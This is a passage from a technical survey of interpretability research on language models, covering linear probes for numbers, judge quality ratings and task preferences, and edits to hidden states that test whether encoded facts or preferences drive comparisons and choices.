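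The probes also transferred poorly between notations. The probe trained on ordinary numbers reached an $R^2$ of only 0.56 on scientific notation, and the probe trained on scientific notation reached 0.34 on ordinary numbers. A probe trained on both notations can succeed by combining two directions, one for each notation, so its success doesn't show that the model places all numbers on a common scale. Poor transfer doesn't rule out a common scale either, because a probe trained on one notation may rely on features specific to it even if a shared direction exists.

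The verdict probes were right on 93% to 99% of the test questions, while the models' own answers were right on only 50% to 70%.

| Model | Model's answers | Verdict probe | Answers after fine-tuning | Answers after fine-tuning with the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 57.8% | 95.6% | 86.7% | 89.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 64.2% | 97.4% | 84.1% | 95.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.8% | 98.4% | 94.4% | 94.6% |
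| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 55.1% | 94.8% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 50.0% | 96.4% | 95.7% | 99.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 53.4% | 93.5% | 87.8% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.0% | 98.9% | 96.2% | 99.0% |

This gap shows that the models' hidden states contained information about the larger number that their answers did not reflect. It doesn't show that the models had worked out the answer but failed to output it. The probes were trained on 8,000 labelled questions, whereas each model's prompt included only one worked example. The probes also read hidden states from prompts without that example, so the probe results and the models' answers were based on different inputs.

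The example in the prompt caused many of the errors. Llama 2 and Mistral almost always answered with the second number, where the correct answer was in the example. When Yuchi and colleagues swapped the two numbers in the example, Llama 2 always answered with the first. More examples improved every model's accuracy, although the small models stayed near chance on the closest pairs. Averaging the log-odds over both orders would show how much of the gap is order bias.

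### Why a verdict probe can rank numbers that a magnitude probe cannot

Yuchi and colleagues also ranked each pair by comparing the magnitudes their probe predicted. This worked for numbers far apart, but accuracy dropped when they differed by less than a factor of two and fell to chance when they were within about 15% of each other. The verdict probes generally did better on close pairs, and much better in four of the seven models.

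The failure is surprising given the median error of 2.3%. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, a probe that accurate would correctly rank two numbers 10% apart about 98% of the time. But the 2.3% comes from one model's best layer on whole numbers, while the ranking test used decimals and all seven models. Many of the errors could also be much larger than the median.

The models may compare the numbers directly. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that the four models with the strongest verdict probes are making the comparison that the prompt asks for, which they could do without magnitudes. Since both numbers have the same number of digits, a model can compare 5.7 × 10² with 580 by matching the digits from the left, and find the answer at the second digit. This would fit Sasaki and colleagues' finding that models compare the numbers and units of written quantities separately.

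The other interpretation is that each number has its own precise code, and the magnitude probe misses the fine part of it. On a clock, for example, the hour hand is enough to tell 2:10 from 5:40, but telling 2:10 from 2:14 requires the minute hand, whose reading starts over every hour instead of rising steadily through the day. A linear probe for the time would therefore mostly learn to read the hour hand.

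Language models do have codes of this kind. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, studied the vectors that represent the tokens for 0 to 999 before a model's first layer. Their probe looks for waves of different lengths in these vectors. A number's position on each wave helps to identify it, like the hands of a clock. The probe recovered the exact number almost perfectly in most of the models they tested, and did better than linear probes. Because each number has only one such vector, they tested the probe on numbers it had not been trained on. Its accuracy fell to zero when they shuffled the vectors or replaced them with random ones. One model, OLMo 2 32B, did not follow the pattern.

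*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that, across six models, such wave-based probes also read input numbers most accurately from later layers. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), linear probes performed poorly on three-digit arithmetic, while other probes, including one that read the answer as an angle on a circle, could recover the model's output. None of these experiments tested comparisons in mixed notation, but they make it plausible that a linear magnitude probe would miss small differences.

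The probes' training could also explain part of the result. A magnitude probe reduces its error mostly by getting the number of digits right, which doesn't help rank these pairs. A verdict probe can reduce its error only by using differences like the one between 570 and 580. The two could therefore perform very differently even with the same information about each number. The number of digits doesn't help the difference probe either. In every model, that probe ranked pairs more accurately than comparing the two predicted magnitudes did, but in four models it was still clearly worse than the verdict probe on close pairs.

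A fairer test would train a probe to score one number at a time and give the larger of two close numbers the higher score. If these scores ranked new pairs as well as the verdict probe does, separate information about each number would be enough to explain the result. This still would not establish an item value in the strict sense, because the network could represent each number in parts and compare them part by part without ever combining them into one value, much as two clock times can be compared by their hour hands first and then their minute hands.

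### Training a model and its probe together

To test whether better internal representations lead to better answers, Yuchi and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the same kind of question. In one version, they trained it only to give correct answers. In the other, they also trained a verdict probe at a layer 90% of the way through the network, and let the probe's error change the model's weights:

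$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + 0.02\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{probe}}.$$

Ordinary fine-tuning raised average accuracy from 57% to 92%, and adding the probe raised it to 95%. The benefit was large for Mistral and the two Qwen models, negligible for Llama 2, and slightly negative for Llama 3.1.

Yuchi and colleagues take this as evidence that better internal knowledge causes better answers. But the additional term rewards the network for making the correct answer easy to read just before the output, so it is largely a second way of teaching the same answer. The result can't show whether the untrained model used the information the first probes found. They acknowledge that they did not change the representations while a model was running.

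They also tried a term that rewarded accurate magnitudes, but it didn't improve the answers. They suggest the magnitudes were already accurate enough. The same result would follow if the models decide close pairs by comparing digits and don't use the magnitudes.

### Utilities for outcomes shown alone

Preferences have no correct value for a probe to predict, so researchers have to derive a target from choices or ratings. Mazeika and colleagues gave each model one outcome at a time, such as receiving a kayak, and used the model's own choices between outcomes to train linear probes to predict the mean and variance of that outcome's utility in Thurstone's formula. The probes were more accurate in larger models and at deeper layers. In the largest models, they predicted choices almost as well as utilities fitted separately to each outcome.

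The probe read the model's hidden states when each outcome appeared alone, so its prediction for the kayak cannot depend on which alternative the kayak is compared with. That makes the prediction a better candidate for an item value than a number read during a comparison. But the model was not choosing anything then, so it might not use this number when it does choose.

The meaning of the probe's accuracy depends on how the data were split between training and testing. A linear probe on a hidden state with thousands of dimensions can generally fit any set of utilities for 500 outcomes. If the test questions were new pairs of outcomes already used in training, the probe could match the separately fitted utilities by memorising them. Only accuracy on new outcomes would show that it had found a general direction for utility.

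Even then, the probe might have found a direction for how desirable people would find an outcome, which larger models represent better because they understand text better. Training a probe on a separate text encoder would show how much of the accuracy comes just from the descriptions. Probes for preferences between tasks face the same problem, because the type of task alone predicts much of what a model chooses.

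### What judges encode about quality

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, trained probes on the hidden states of LLM judges from just before each judge wrote its rating. Each judge saw one reply at a time. The researchers then checked, on ten collections of paired replies, whether the reply that people or GPT-4 preferred got the higher score.

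Probes on the judge Phi-4 were right on 79% to 80% of pairs on average, compared with 74% for its stated ratings on a ten-point scale. For Qwen3 14B, accuracy was 78% with probes and 74% with stated ratings. Part of the probes' advantage comes from ties between stated ratings, which the researchers broke at random. The probes produce decimal scores, which hardly ever tie. An average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability Phi-4 gave each one, also reached 80% without any training.

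The probes do not seem to be just a sharper version of the stated rating. For Phi-4, they beat the stated ratings by 29 percentage points on JudgeBench but trailed them by about 9 points on LFQA, a set of long answers to questions. In matching ratings of single replies, Phi-4's probes had a correlation of about 0.47, compared with 0.59 for its stated ratings. Girrbach and colleagues think that training pushed the probes' scores towards the extremes, which lowers this correlation without necessarily changing the ranking. Some of the probes had learned to separate replies by strong models from replies by weak ones, so they may partly detect which kind of model wrote a text.

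*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' scores and probes' predictions with expert ratings. Two judges with 27 billion parameters each, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, rated 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5 on four criteria. The researchers trained probes on 1,280 of the summaries, using the hidden state at the last token of the prompt in a late layer. The table shows how well the judges' scores and the probes' predictions agreed with the experts on the other 320, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

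| Criterion | Gemma 3: reported score | Gemma 3: probe | Qwen 3.5: reported score | Qwen 3.5: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Consistency with the article | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Fluency | −0.42 | 0.58 | −0.11 | 0.59 |
| Relevance | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.58 |

The probes did better in seven of the eight cases, but the largest gap, for fluency, is partly due to the judges scoring lower than the experts. The experts gave 86% of summaries a 5 for fluency, while both judges usually gave lower scores. One reason may be that the judges were prompted to mark down formatting problems, and every summary was in lower case. Their unrounded fluency scores still had a modest positive rank correlation with the experts' ratings, 0.25 for Gemma and 0.30 for Qwen. Comparing two summaries depends only on which one scores higher, even if both scores are too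 low, so the probes add less for ranking than the table suggests. Haldar and colleagues also trained a probe on the judge's output probabilities to allow for such miscalibration, and it narrowed the gap but did not close it.

The probe may have predicted the ratings partly by recognising which system wrote each summary. The summaries came from 16 systems working on the same 100 articles, so every system, and nearly every article, appeared in both the training and test data. The article explained almost none of the variation in expert ratings, but the system explained up to 31%. The researchers argue that a probe that only recognised systems would predict all four criteria about equally well. They also checked simple statistics of the summary text, which reached an agreement of at most 0.14.

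Their results also bear on whether a judge has one value for quality. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a hidden state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once, and looked for features that separated good summaries from bad ones. For a single criterion, the features found in two halves of the data had an overlap of 0.86 in Gemma and 0.83 in Qwen. Between different criteria, the overlap was only 0.62 and 0.40. These judges therefore seem to hold several partly separate assessments of a summary. If asked which of two summaries was better overall, a judge could combine its assessments into one value for each summary, or compare the summaries one criterion at a time.

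Both studies took their targets from the opinions of people or other models and had the judges rate texts one at a time. Neither tested whether the encoded quality predicts which text the same judge picks when given two side by side.

### The value of a next step

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes*, looked for values in models that write out their reasoning. Partway through a mathematics problem, a model often has several plausible next tokens. The researchers defined a token's value as the chance that the model reaches the correct answer after writing it, and estimated that chance from 128 sampled continuations per token. They then subtracted the average value of the plausible tokens at that point, so the probe could not score well just by detecting easy problems.

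In Qwen3 1.7B, the best probe gave the higher score to the better of two tokens about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, counting only pairs whose values differed by at least 8 percentage points. A probe given only the token's identity reached 52%, as did ranking the tokens by the model's own probabilities. Accuracy was close to 50% when the researchers shuffled the values or chose dimensions of the hidden state at random.

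The 59% is probably somewhat too high, because it is the best result from a search over many layers, parts of the network and numbers of dimensions, and the shuffled versions did not repeat that search. But on 100 new problems, the share of correct answers rose from 50.2% to 54.5% when Yang and colleagues used the probe to choose the next token at up to 64 uncertain points. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is 0.6 to 8.3 percentage points.

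This shows that the probe's scores contain useful information, but not that the model uses that information, because the researchers used the scores outside the model and didn't change its hidden states. The model's own probabilities suggest that it doesn't, since if it chose tokens by these values, its probabilities should rank them much better than 52%.

### Values that a model holds but does not use

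A value that a probe can read from a hidden state sometimes cannot affect the answer. For example, a probe might recover the Danube's length perfectly from the hidden state at "Danube" after the last layer. But the answer comes from the final token, and no later layer remains to carry information there from "Danube". Replacing the state at "Danube" with random numbers would therefore leave the answer unchanged.

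*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports such a case in vision transformers, which apply the same kind of network to images. The models had to count objects. At the last layer, probes could read the count from the hidden states for the parts of the image that contained the objects, but patching those states no longer affected the answer.

Earlier layers can also hold values that the model doesn't use. Cacioli found that the hidden states of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B arranged numbers, durations and distances by the logarithm of their size, but both models performed at chance when comparing durations or distances. Cacioli then shifted the states along the direction that tracked a number's magnitude. In early layers, this changed comparisons 4.1 times as much as shifts in random directions did. In later layers, where the arrangement by size was clearest, it changed them only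 1.2 times as much. Shifting along one direction could miss values encoded in other directions, but the layer where a value is easiest to read is evidently a poor guide to where the model uses it.

A probe may also succeed by reading something that is only correlated with its target. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a probe for parts of speech that actually detects how common a word is. A probe for river length could likewise detect how famous the river is. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) ranked features by their weight in a probe and by their influence on the model's output. Many features with a large weight in the probe had little effect on the model's behaviour, though a smaller set was important to both.

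Sometimes a model's hidden states contain the correct answer, but the model doesn't use it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes a task in which a model had to report the right value from about 50 candidates. When it reported a wrong value, a probe on the last layer still found the right one 74% of the time, compared with 2% by chance.

A failed probe is no more reliable as evidence that a model doesn't use a value. In the middle layers of the vision transformers, probes recovered little about the count from the states at the objects' positions, but patching those states changed the answer. To test whether a model uses a river's length or a composer's year of birth in a comparison, researchers have to change what the hidden states encode about it and see whether the model's answer changes too.

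## Changing an encoded fact to change a comparison

Two studies from 2024 edited what hidden states encode about people and places. The first changed the years and other quantities that models stated. The second changed models' answers to questions such as whether one person was born before another. Both used partial least squares to find the directions to edit, which limits what the edits can show.

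### Partial least squares in plain words

Suppose we have a hidden state and a year of birth for each of 1,000 people. Partial least squares looks for the direction in which the states vary most closely with the year. After subtracting the averages from the states $H$ and the years $y$, the first direction is

$$w_1 = \arg\max_{\lVert w \rVert = 1} \mathrm{Cov}(Hw, y) = \frac{H^{\top} y}{\lVert H^{\top} y \rVert}.$$

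The formula weights each person's state by how much later or earlier than average that person was born, then adds up the results. If half the people were born in 1800 and half in 1900, the direction points from the average state of the first group to that of the second. The direction therefore reflects everything that differs between the groups. If the later group has more footballers and fewer monarchs, the direction partly encodes occupation.

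The method finds the second component by removing what the first one accounts for and repeating the search. *Cheap and Powerful Tests for Supervised Subspaces* (Lenartowicz and Plisiecki, 2026) points out that predicting a single number can take several components just because the predictors are correlated. Needing five components to predict year of birth therefore doesn't mean that the model stores five separate facts about it.

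### Editing the year that a model states

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, asked Llama 2 13B questions like "In what year was Karl Popper born?" They took the hidden state at the last token of the name, about 30% of the way through the network, and used it to predict the year in the model's own answer. Seven components explained 91% of the variation in birth years. When they shuffled the years among the people, they found nothing predictive.

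They then added multiples of one direction at a time to the hidden states of new people and places, keeping the edits within a range set by the training data. Without an edit, the model correctly output 1902 as Popper's birth year. The table shows its answers after edits along two of the components.

| Strength of edit | First component | Fifth component |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1941 | 2012 |
| 0.5 | 1932 | 1964 |
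| 0 | 1902 | 1902 |
| −0.5 | 1619 | 1882 |
| −1.0 | 1815 | 1880 |

Editing along the fifth component shifted the model's stated year in almost perfect order, while editing along the first made it jump to 1619 and back. The direction most closely related to birth year is therefore not always the best one for editing it. Across 100 people, the rank correlation between the strength of the edit and the stated year averaged 0.84, where 1 means that a stronger edit always gives a later year. For city and country populations, the average was 0.65.

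The edits also changed properties they weren't meant to change. Moving a person along the birth-year direction shifted the stated year of death too, with a correlation of 0.68. Some of this is expected, because people born later usually die later. But across all the properties tested, the average correlation was 0.85 for the property the researchers meant to change and 0.58 for the others. In the smaller Llama 2 7B, the figures were 0.65 and 0.53. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that some directions encode small versus large in general, and that the model converts this into a year or a population depending on the question.

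The paper ends by asking whether a model that places Einstein and Popper in the right order along a birth-year direction also correctly answers which of them was born earlier.

### Editing the answer to a comparison

El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues, including Heinzerling and Inui, studied this question in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (2024). They asked Llama 3 8B Instruct yes-or-no questions about years of birth, years of death and latitudes, such as "Was Cristiano born before Messi?" They first asked the model for each value separately and dropped the people and places it got wrong. They used the rest in 5,000 comparison questions and tried ten wordings of each.

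| Attribute | Stated values correct, best wording | Comparisons correct, best wording | Comparisons correct, worst wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of birth | 72.3% | 75.6% | 50.0% |
| Year of death | 67.0% | 74.8% | 50.1% |
| Latitude | 72.0% | 56.0% | 37.8% |

Even with the best wording, the model got a quarter of the year comparisons wrong, although it could state both years correctly. This matches the finding of Lehmann and colleagues that a model's answers to comparisons can contradict values the model can state. On latitude comparisons, the model did barely better than chance.

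The researchers then kept the comparisons that the model had answered correctly and fitted partial least squares to the hidden states at the last token of each name. Five components explained more than 80% of the variation in all three attributes. To test whether the model uses this information, they left the first name alone and edited the hidden state at the last token of the second:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert},$$

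where $v$ is the first component and $\alpha$ is the strength of the edit. They made the edit at one layer at a time and counted how many answers changed.

For births and deaths, the edit changed clearly more answers than a random direction did, but only in roughly the first half of the network. The birth-year experiment gave similar results in two other models. In Mistral 7B, the effect peaked around layer 11 and disappeared around layer 16. In Qwen2.5 7B, it peaked around layers 3 and 12 and also disappeared around layer 16.

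By the middle layers, the model may have already copied the year to a later token or finished the comparison, so an edit at the second name would come too late. Hindupur and colleagues found that the same Qwen model compares written numbers in layers 14 and 15. A similar process for birth years would fit this timing.

Latitude was about as easy to read from the hidden states as the years were, but editing it had little more effect than an edit in a random direction. We would expect this if the model encoded latitude but hardly used it to answer. Selecting correct answers doesn't help much, because if the model knew some answers and guessed the rest, an accuracy of 56% would mean that almost four in five of its correct answers were lucky guesses.

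### Any change of answer or the predicted one

El-Shangiti and colleagues conclude that the model first extracts each entity's attribute and then uses these attributes to answer. But their measure counts every change of answer, including changes in the wrong direction. For example, if the edit makes Messi's encoded birth year later, the model should become more likely to answer "yes" to "Was Cristiano born before Messi?" A change from "yes" to "no" contradicts this prediction but still adds to the measured effect.

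Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions correctly, half with "yes" and half with "no", and making the second person's birth year later changes 300 of those answers. The share of changed answers is 30% whichever way they change. If all 300 go from "no" to "yes", the edit has done what the two-step account predicts. If 150 go each way, the edit has only disrupted the model.

The measure also counts changes to an answer other than "yes" or "no". This is a particular problem for Qwen2.5 7B. In each of the four wordings where the answer options were "True" or "False", or "Correct" or "Incorrect", it gave the exact expected answer to fewer than 10% of the birth questions. Guessing would give about 50%, so most of its replies must have been in the wrong format. It reached 58% with its best wording.

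A measure that takes direction into account would compare two opposite edits. For question $i$, let $\ell_i^{+}$ be the log-odds of "yes" after making the second person's birth year later, and $\ell_i^{-}$ the log-odds after an equally strong edit in the opposite direction. The average effect is

$$D = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(\ell_i^{+} - \ell_i^{-}\right).$$

If both edits merely disrupt the model in the same way, or both make "yes" more likely, $D$ is zero. If the model uses the encoded year as predicted, $D$ is positive.

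With these questions, even a positive $D$ would not show that the direction represents birth year. All ten wordings of the birth question ask whether the first person was born first, so a later birth year for the second person always favours "yes", and a direction that represented "yes" rather than a year would also pass the test. The training may have produced such a direction, at least in part, because the hidden state at the second name can already contain the answer. Among correctly answered questions, the second person tends to have a later birth year when the answer is "yes", so partial least squares could pick up a signal for "yes" along with the year.

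Researchers could check the result by asking whether the first person was born *after* the second, since the same edit should then favour "no". They could also learn the direction from questions about one person, as Heinzerling and Inui did, and then apply it to comparisons. If that worked, it would be much better evidence that the model uses the same encoding to state a year and to compare two years.

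### How strong is the comparison with random directions?

Random directions are an easy standard to beat because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any that the model uses. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, compared random directions with one that makes Qwen3 14B less inclined to flatter users. They adjusted the strength of each edit so that all the edits disturbed the model's output on unrelated text equally. The real direction shifted the model's preference between two answers by 4.23 on average. Only 5% of completely random directions shifted it by more than 2.35, but when the random directions were drawn from the eight dimensions in which the hidden states varied most, 5% shifted it by more than 3.84.

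So a direction can outperform random ones partly because it lies where hidden states normally vary. This could also be true of the birth-year direction. Luo and colleagues also reversed their direction exactly, and the effect changed from 4.23 to −3.90. El-Shangiti and colleagues do not report this check.

The strength of the edit, $\alpha$, also matters. El-Shangiti and colleagues derived it from the first component, and they acknowledge that their results depend heavily on $\alpha$ and that they did not explore how much. Making a footballer's encoded birth year 30 years later should change the answer only if the other player was born within those 30 years. A much stronger edit could change many more answers by pushing the hidden state far outside its normal range.

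### One encoded year or two?

If all these checks came out well, we would know that the second person's encoded birth year influences the verdict, but we would not know whether the model compares it with the first person's.

A model that ignored the first person could produce the same result by answering "yes" whenever the second person was born later than the typical person in the data set, and "no" otherwise. If the pairs are random, this rule is right 75% of the time on average, whatever the distribution of birth years. If the second person was born later than 90% of the others, "yes" is right 90% of the time, and if they are in the middle, it is right half the time. Llama 3's best accuracy was 75.6%, close to what this rule would achieve.

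Llama probably also uses the first person's year, but this experiment can't show it. Editing the first name would test this, because making that person's birth year later should favour "no". If the model compares the two years, making both later by the same amount should leave its answer about the same.

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024), a small transformer trained from scratch does learn to use two values. It retrieves the attribute values of both entities in its lower layers and then compares them. Transformers can therefore compare entities in two steps, though a model trained on ordinary text might not work this way.

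The edit also can't show that the encoded attribute is specifically a year. Moving a name along the first component may make the person seem more modern in many ways at once, and the model could use these associations to judge who came first without comparing two years.

### Other ways to change the facts

Researchers can also test whether comparisons follow encoded facts by changing the model's weights instead of its hidden states. In *Propagation and Pitfalls*, Hua, Guo and colleagues (2024) edited models to swap, for example, two ice hockey teams' numbers of championships, then asked questions such as which team had won more. They counted only answers that changed from the original one to the one that the new facts implied. After fine-tuning on the new facts, answers changed this way in only 13% to 19% of comparison questions that the models answered without written reasoning, compared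 with 41% to 75% when the prompt contained the new facts.

The models had learned the new sentences, since fine-tuning had usually made the new facts more probable than the old ones, but they rarely applied them in comparisons. An edited fact may be stored differently from one learned in pretraining, so this doesn't show that models normally compare without using stored facts.

Another editing method, MEMIT, changed 34% to 41% of the answers as predicted, but it damaged the models so badly that less than 5% of their written reasoning on these questions was coherent. If a question has only two possible answers and the model was right before the edit, any switch to the other answer counts as a success, so a model reduced to guessing would score about 50%. A test must include cases in which the edit should leave the answer unchanged to distinguish a model that uses the new fact from one that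 is damaged.

Sasaki and colleagues did include such cases in their work on written quantities like 110 cm and 1.2 m. They searched for parts of the hidden state that carried chosen variables, replaced those parts with the corresponding ones from other prompts, and checked whether the model gave the answer implied by the new values. Only half the replacements should have changed the answer, so an edit that always changed it would have scored 50%.

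On matched sets of questions in Qwen3 4B Base, edits that treated each quantity as one value on a common scale gave the predicted answer 81% of the time. Edits to the difference between the two numbers and the difference between the two units did so 89% of the time. The rate fell to about 50% when the researchers swapped the parts for numbers and units with each other, or chose the parts at random.

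The 81% score means the hidden states also carry usable information about each whole quantity, but the higher score for the differences is further evidence for direct comparison. The edits worked best at the end of the second quantity.

Hindupur and colleagues could also predict how the answer would change when they edited the encoding of two written numbers. But in both studies the prompt contained the numbers, so the model did not have to recall them. For facts about people, *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) fitted one and two components to birth years in two newer Llama models. A fit alone can't show whether a comparison depends on the encoded year.

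## Changing an encoded preference to change a choice

Researchers can infer a model's preferences from its choices, find them in its hidden states, and then edit them in a similar way. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) took all three steps for choices between tasks.

### One number for each of 6,000 tasks

The 6,000 tasks were single prompts from five public collections. They included real requests to chatbots, competition mathematics, harmful requests, and requests that bring two values into conflict. Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B received two tasks at a time, chose one and completed it. The researchers used these choices to fit a utility to each task, as Mazeika and colleagues had done with outcomes.

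They then gave the model each task alone, as an ordinary request, and recorded a hidden state at the end of the prompt, just before the reply. They trained a linear probe to predict the utilities of 5,000 tasks from these states and tested it on 1,000 other tasks, whose utilities came from a separate round of choices. For a harder test, the researchers sorted the tasks into 14 topics, trained the probe on 13 and tested it on the remaining one. The table shows the correlation between predicted and fitted utilities.

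| Model | New tasks | Tasks on an unseen topic |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Qwen-3.5-122B | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The figures for unseen topics pool the predictions for all topics, so they partly reflect how well the probe ranked whole topics, such as harmful requests below creative writing, as well as tasks within each topic.

A probe on a separate text encoder with 8 billion parameters predicted both models' utilities less well than probes on their own hidden states did, and the gap was wider on unseen topics. The hidden states therefore contain useful information that this encoder's summary of the task lacks. That information need not be a preference, because the two models are much larger than the encoder and may simply represent the content of a task better.

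### Why the probe saw one task at a time

*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) shows how results from a probe that sees two items can mislead. The first version of the paper argued that a small model encodes which of two replies people prefer as a comparison, not as a property of each reply, partly because a probe that scored each reply separately did worse than chance. The revised version concludes that linear probes can't distinguish between these accounts, because a linear score for the difference between two replies is always the difference between two separate scores. Kirin also measured the linear probe's accuracy again and found that it picked the preferred reply in about 61% of new pairs, not 84.5%.

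Gilg and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by applying their probe to a prompt that contains only one task. The number the probe assigns therefore cannot depend on an alternative, as with the outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues showed alone. An item value must have this property, but if the model compared items directly, there would be no reason to expect a number that has it.

Here too, the researchers recorded the model's hidden states when it wasn't choosing. The single prompt is also an instruction to carry out the task, so the state may reflect how likely the model is to comply, or an estimate of how well it will do. To connect the number to choices, the researchers had to edit it while the model was choosing.

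### Describing a task and rating it

If a model likes mathematics, a probe that merely detects mathematics problems will give them high scores. Gilg and colleagues call the representation read by such a probe descriptive. They call a representation evaluative if it encodes how good the model takes something to be and influences the model's choices. For example, a model could represent an ice cream descriptively as cold or evaluatively as good. They look for three signs of an evaluative representation: editing it should change choices, the rating of the same item should change when the model's preferences do, and the representation should apply to things that have little else in common.

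To change the model's preferences, the researchers added sentences such as "You adore cheese" or "You hate cheese" to the prompt. On tasks about the subject mentioned, changes in the probe's score correlated at 0.95 with changes in how often the model chose the task. The correlation was still 0.86 when the subject appeared in an unrelated kind of task, such as a mathematics problem about cheese. It was 0.88 when the prompt was positive about the subject and negative about the kind of task, or the reverse.

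In the subtlest version, the prompt contained a ten-sentence biography, and only one sentence changed, from expressing an interest in a subject to expressing a dislike of it. Among 50 tasks, the one on that subject had the largest difference in score in 36 of 40 comparisons for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen.

A probe that detects only the content of the task would fail these tests, because the tasks stayed the same while the rest of the prompt changed. But the score might be a prediction about the character in the prompt, since a reader can infer that someone who adores cheese would pick the task about cheese. For a chatbot playing that character, it isn't obvious that such a prediction differs from a preference.

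The researchers used the text encoder again to test how much a probe could detect from the text alone. They paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics and added a compliant answer to each request. At the end of the answer, the Gemma probe scored the harmful version 4.52 points lower on average. When the prompt told Gemma to be a cruel character, the probe scored the harmful version 1.15 points higher. The encoder's probe scored the harmful version 3.23 points lower without that prompt and 1.01 points lower with it.

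This reversal occurred only in Gemma and only at the end of the answer. At the end of the user's message, and in Qwen at both positions, the gap between harmful and harmless versions narrowed but did not reverse. The encoder's probe also reversed when the prompt ordered the model to lie, and began to rate false statements above true ones. The two probes therefore differ in degree, and the encoder comparison is weaker evidence than the Gemma reversal alone suggests.

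The third sign comes from testing the probe on statements. Although the probe was trained only on tasks, it scored true statements higher than false ones, by 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.3 in Qwen.

### One direction for several personas

Gilg and colleagues also wrote prompts for six personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and the cruel character, and fitted separate utilities to each one's choices. A probe trained on the default assistant predicted all six personas' preferences better than the assistant's own utilities did, so it had learned more than what the assistant likes. The cruel persona's utilities correlated at −0.15 with the assistant's utilities, but at 0.24 with the probe's predictions.

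A correlation of 0.24 still explains only about 6% of the variation. When a probe trained on one persona scored tasks for another, its predictions correlated at 0.43 on average with the second persona's preferences and at 0.67 with the first's. So the direction only partly tracks a change of persona. The rest of its score could well be descriptive, such as a lasting bonus for topics the first persona liked.

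Personas can also come from training. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on the ordinary model predicted the preferences of eleven versions trained to have different characters better than the ordinary model's utilities did. In Qwen-3.5-122B, probes failed to transfer between the default assistant and a version trained to be sadistic. The correlations were −0.10 in one direction and 0.05 in the other, although probes trained separately on each reached 0.94 and 0.71.

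### Pushing one task up and the other down

For the steering experiment, Gilg and colleagues again used prompts with two tasks. They added the probe's direction to the hidden states at every token of one task and subtracted it at every token of the other, at layer 23 of Gemma's 62. The largest edit was 6% of the average length of a hidden state at that layer, because stronger edits made the output less coherent. As the edit to a task went from −6% to +6%, the share of trials in which Gemma chose that task rose from about 1% to about 99%, or from −4.6 to 4.6 in log-odds. Random directions of the same size had no effect.

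The researchers used 50 pairs of tasks to choose the layer and 150 pairs for the main test, but 38 of the 150 included a task from the original 50. They also chose 6% after seeing the results. Neither the overlap nor the late choice of 6% could plausibly produce an effect this large.

The strength of the edit is a bigger concern. A hidden state with 5,376 dimensions typically has a component along a random direction that is about 1.4% of the state's length, so an edit of 6% may push a task's score well beyond those of real tasks. On the value-first account, raising a task's encoded value should change the choice margin as much as replacing the task with one whose value is higher by the same amount. Testing this would require scaling the edits by the normal spread of the probe's scores.

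Random directions are also a weak control, as Luo and colleagues found. A better control could use other directions from the Gemma study. After removing the main direction from Gemma's hidden states, the researchers could train new probes that predicted utilities almost as well on familiar topics but much worse on unseen ones. If steering along these probes' directions had little effect, that would link the main result to whatever generalises across topics.

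When the researchers edited only one task, the swing in Gemma's choices was about half as large. When both tasks were harmless, almost all of the swing came from negative edits. Gemma nearly always rejected a task after a strong negative edit, but a positive edit barely made it more likely to choose the task. When at least one task was harmful, positive and negative edits had about equally large effects.

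Plain subtraction of two values does not predict this asymmetry, because under subtraction a step up would move the log-odds as far as a step down. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the cause is saturation: Gemma's values for most harmless tasks are already so high that there is little room to raise them. Results with the cruel persona, which dislikes harmless tasks, support this explanation, because a positive edit to one of two harmless tasks raised that task's share of choices above 70%.

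The same pattern would arise if Gemma checked each task for a reason to reject it instead of using finely graded values. A negative edit would add a reason, and a positive edit would make Gemma more likely to choose the task only if there was a reason to remove. The two explanations differ about how Gemma makes ordinary choices between harmless tasks on the same topic. If graded values decide these choices, the probe's scores should predict them. Correlations pooled over all kinds of tasks can't test this.

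### Where to read and where to edit

Steering worked best at layer 23 and was effective mainly between layers 17 and 26. The probe predicted utilities best at layer 32, with little change in accuracy between layers 26 and 35.

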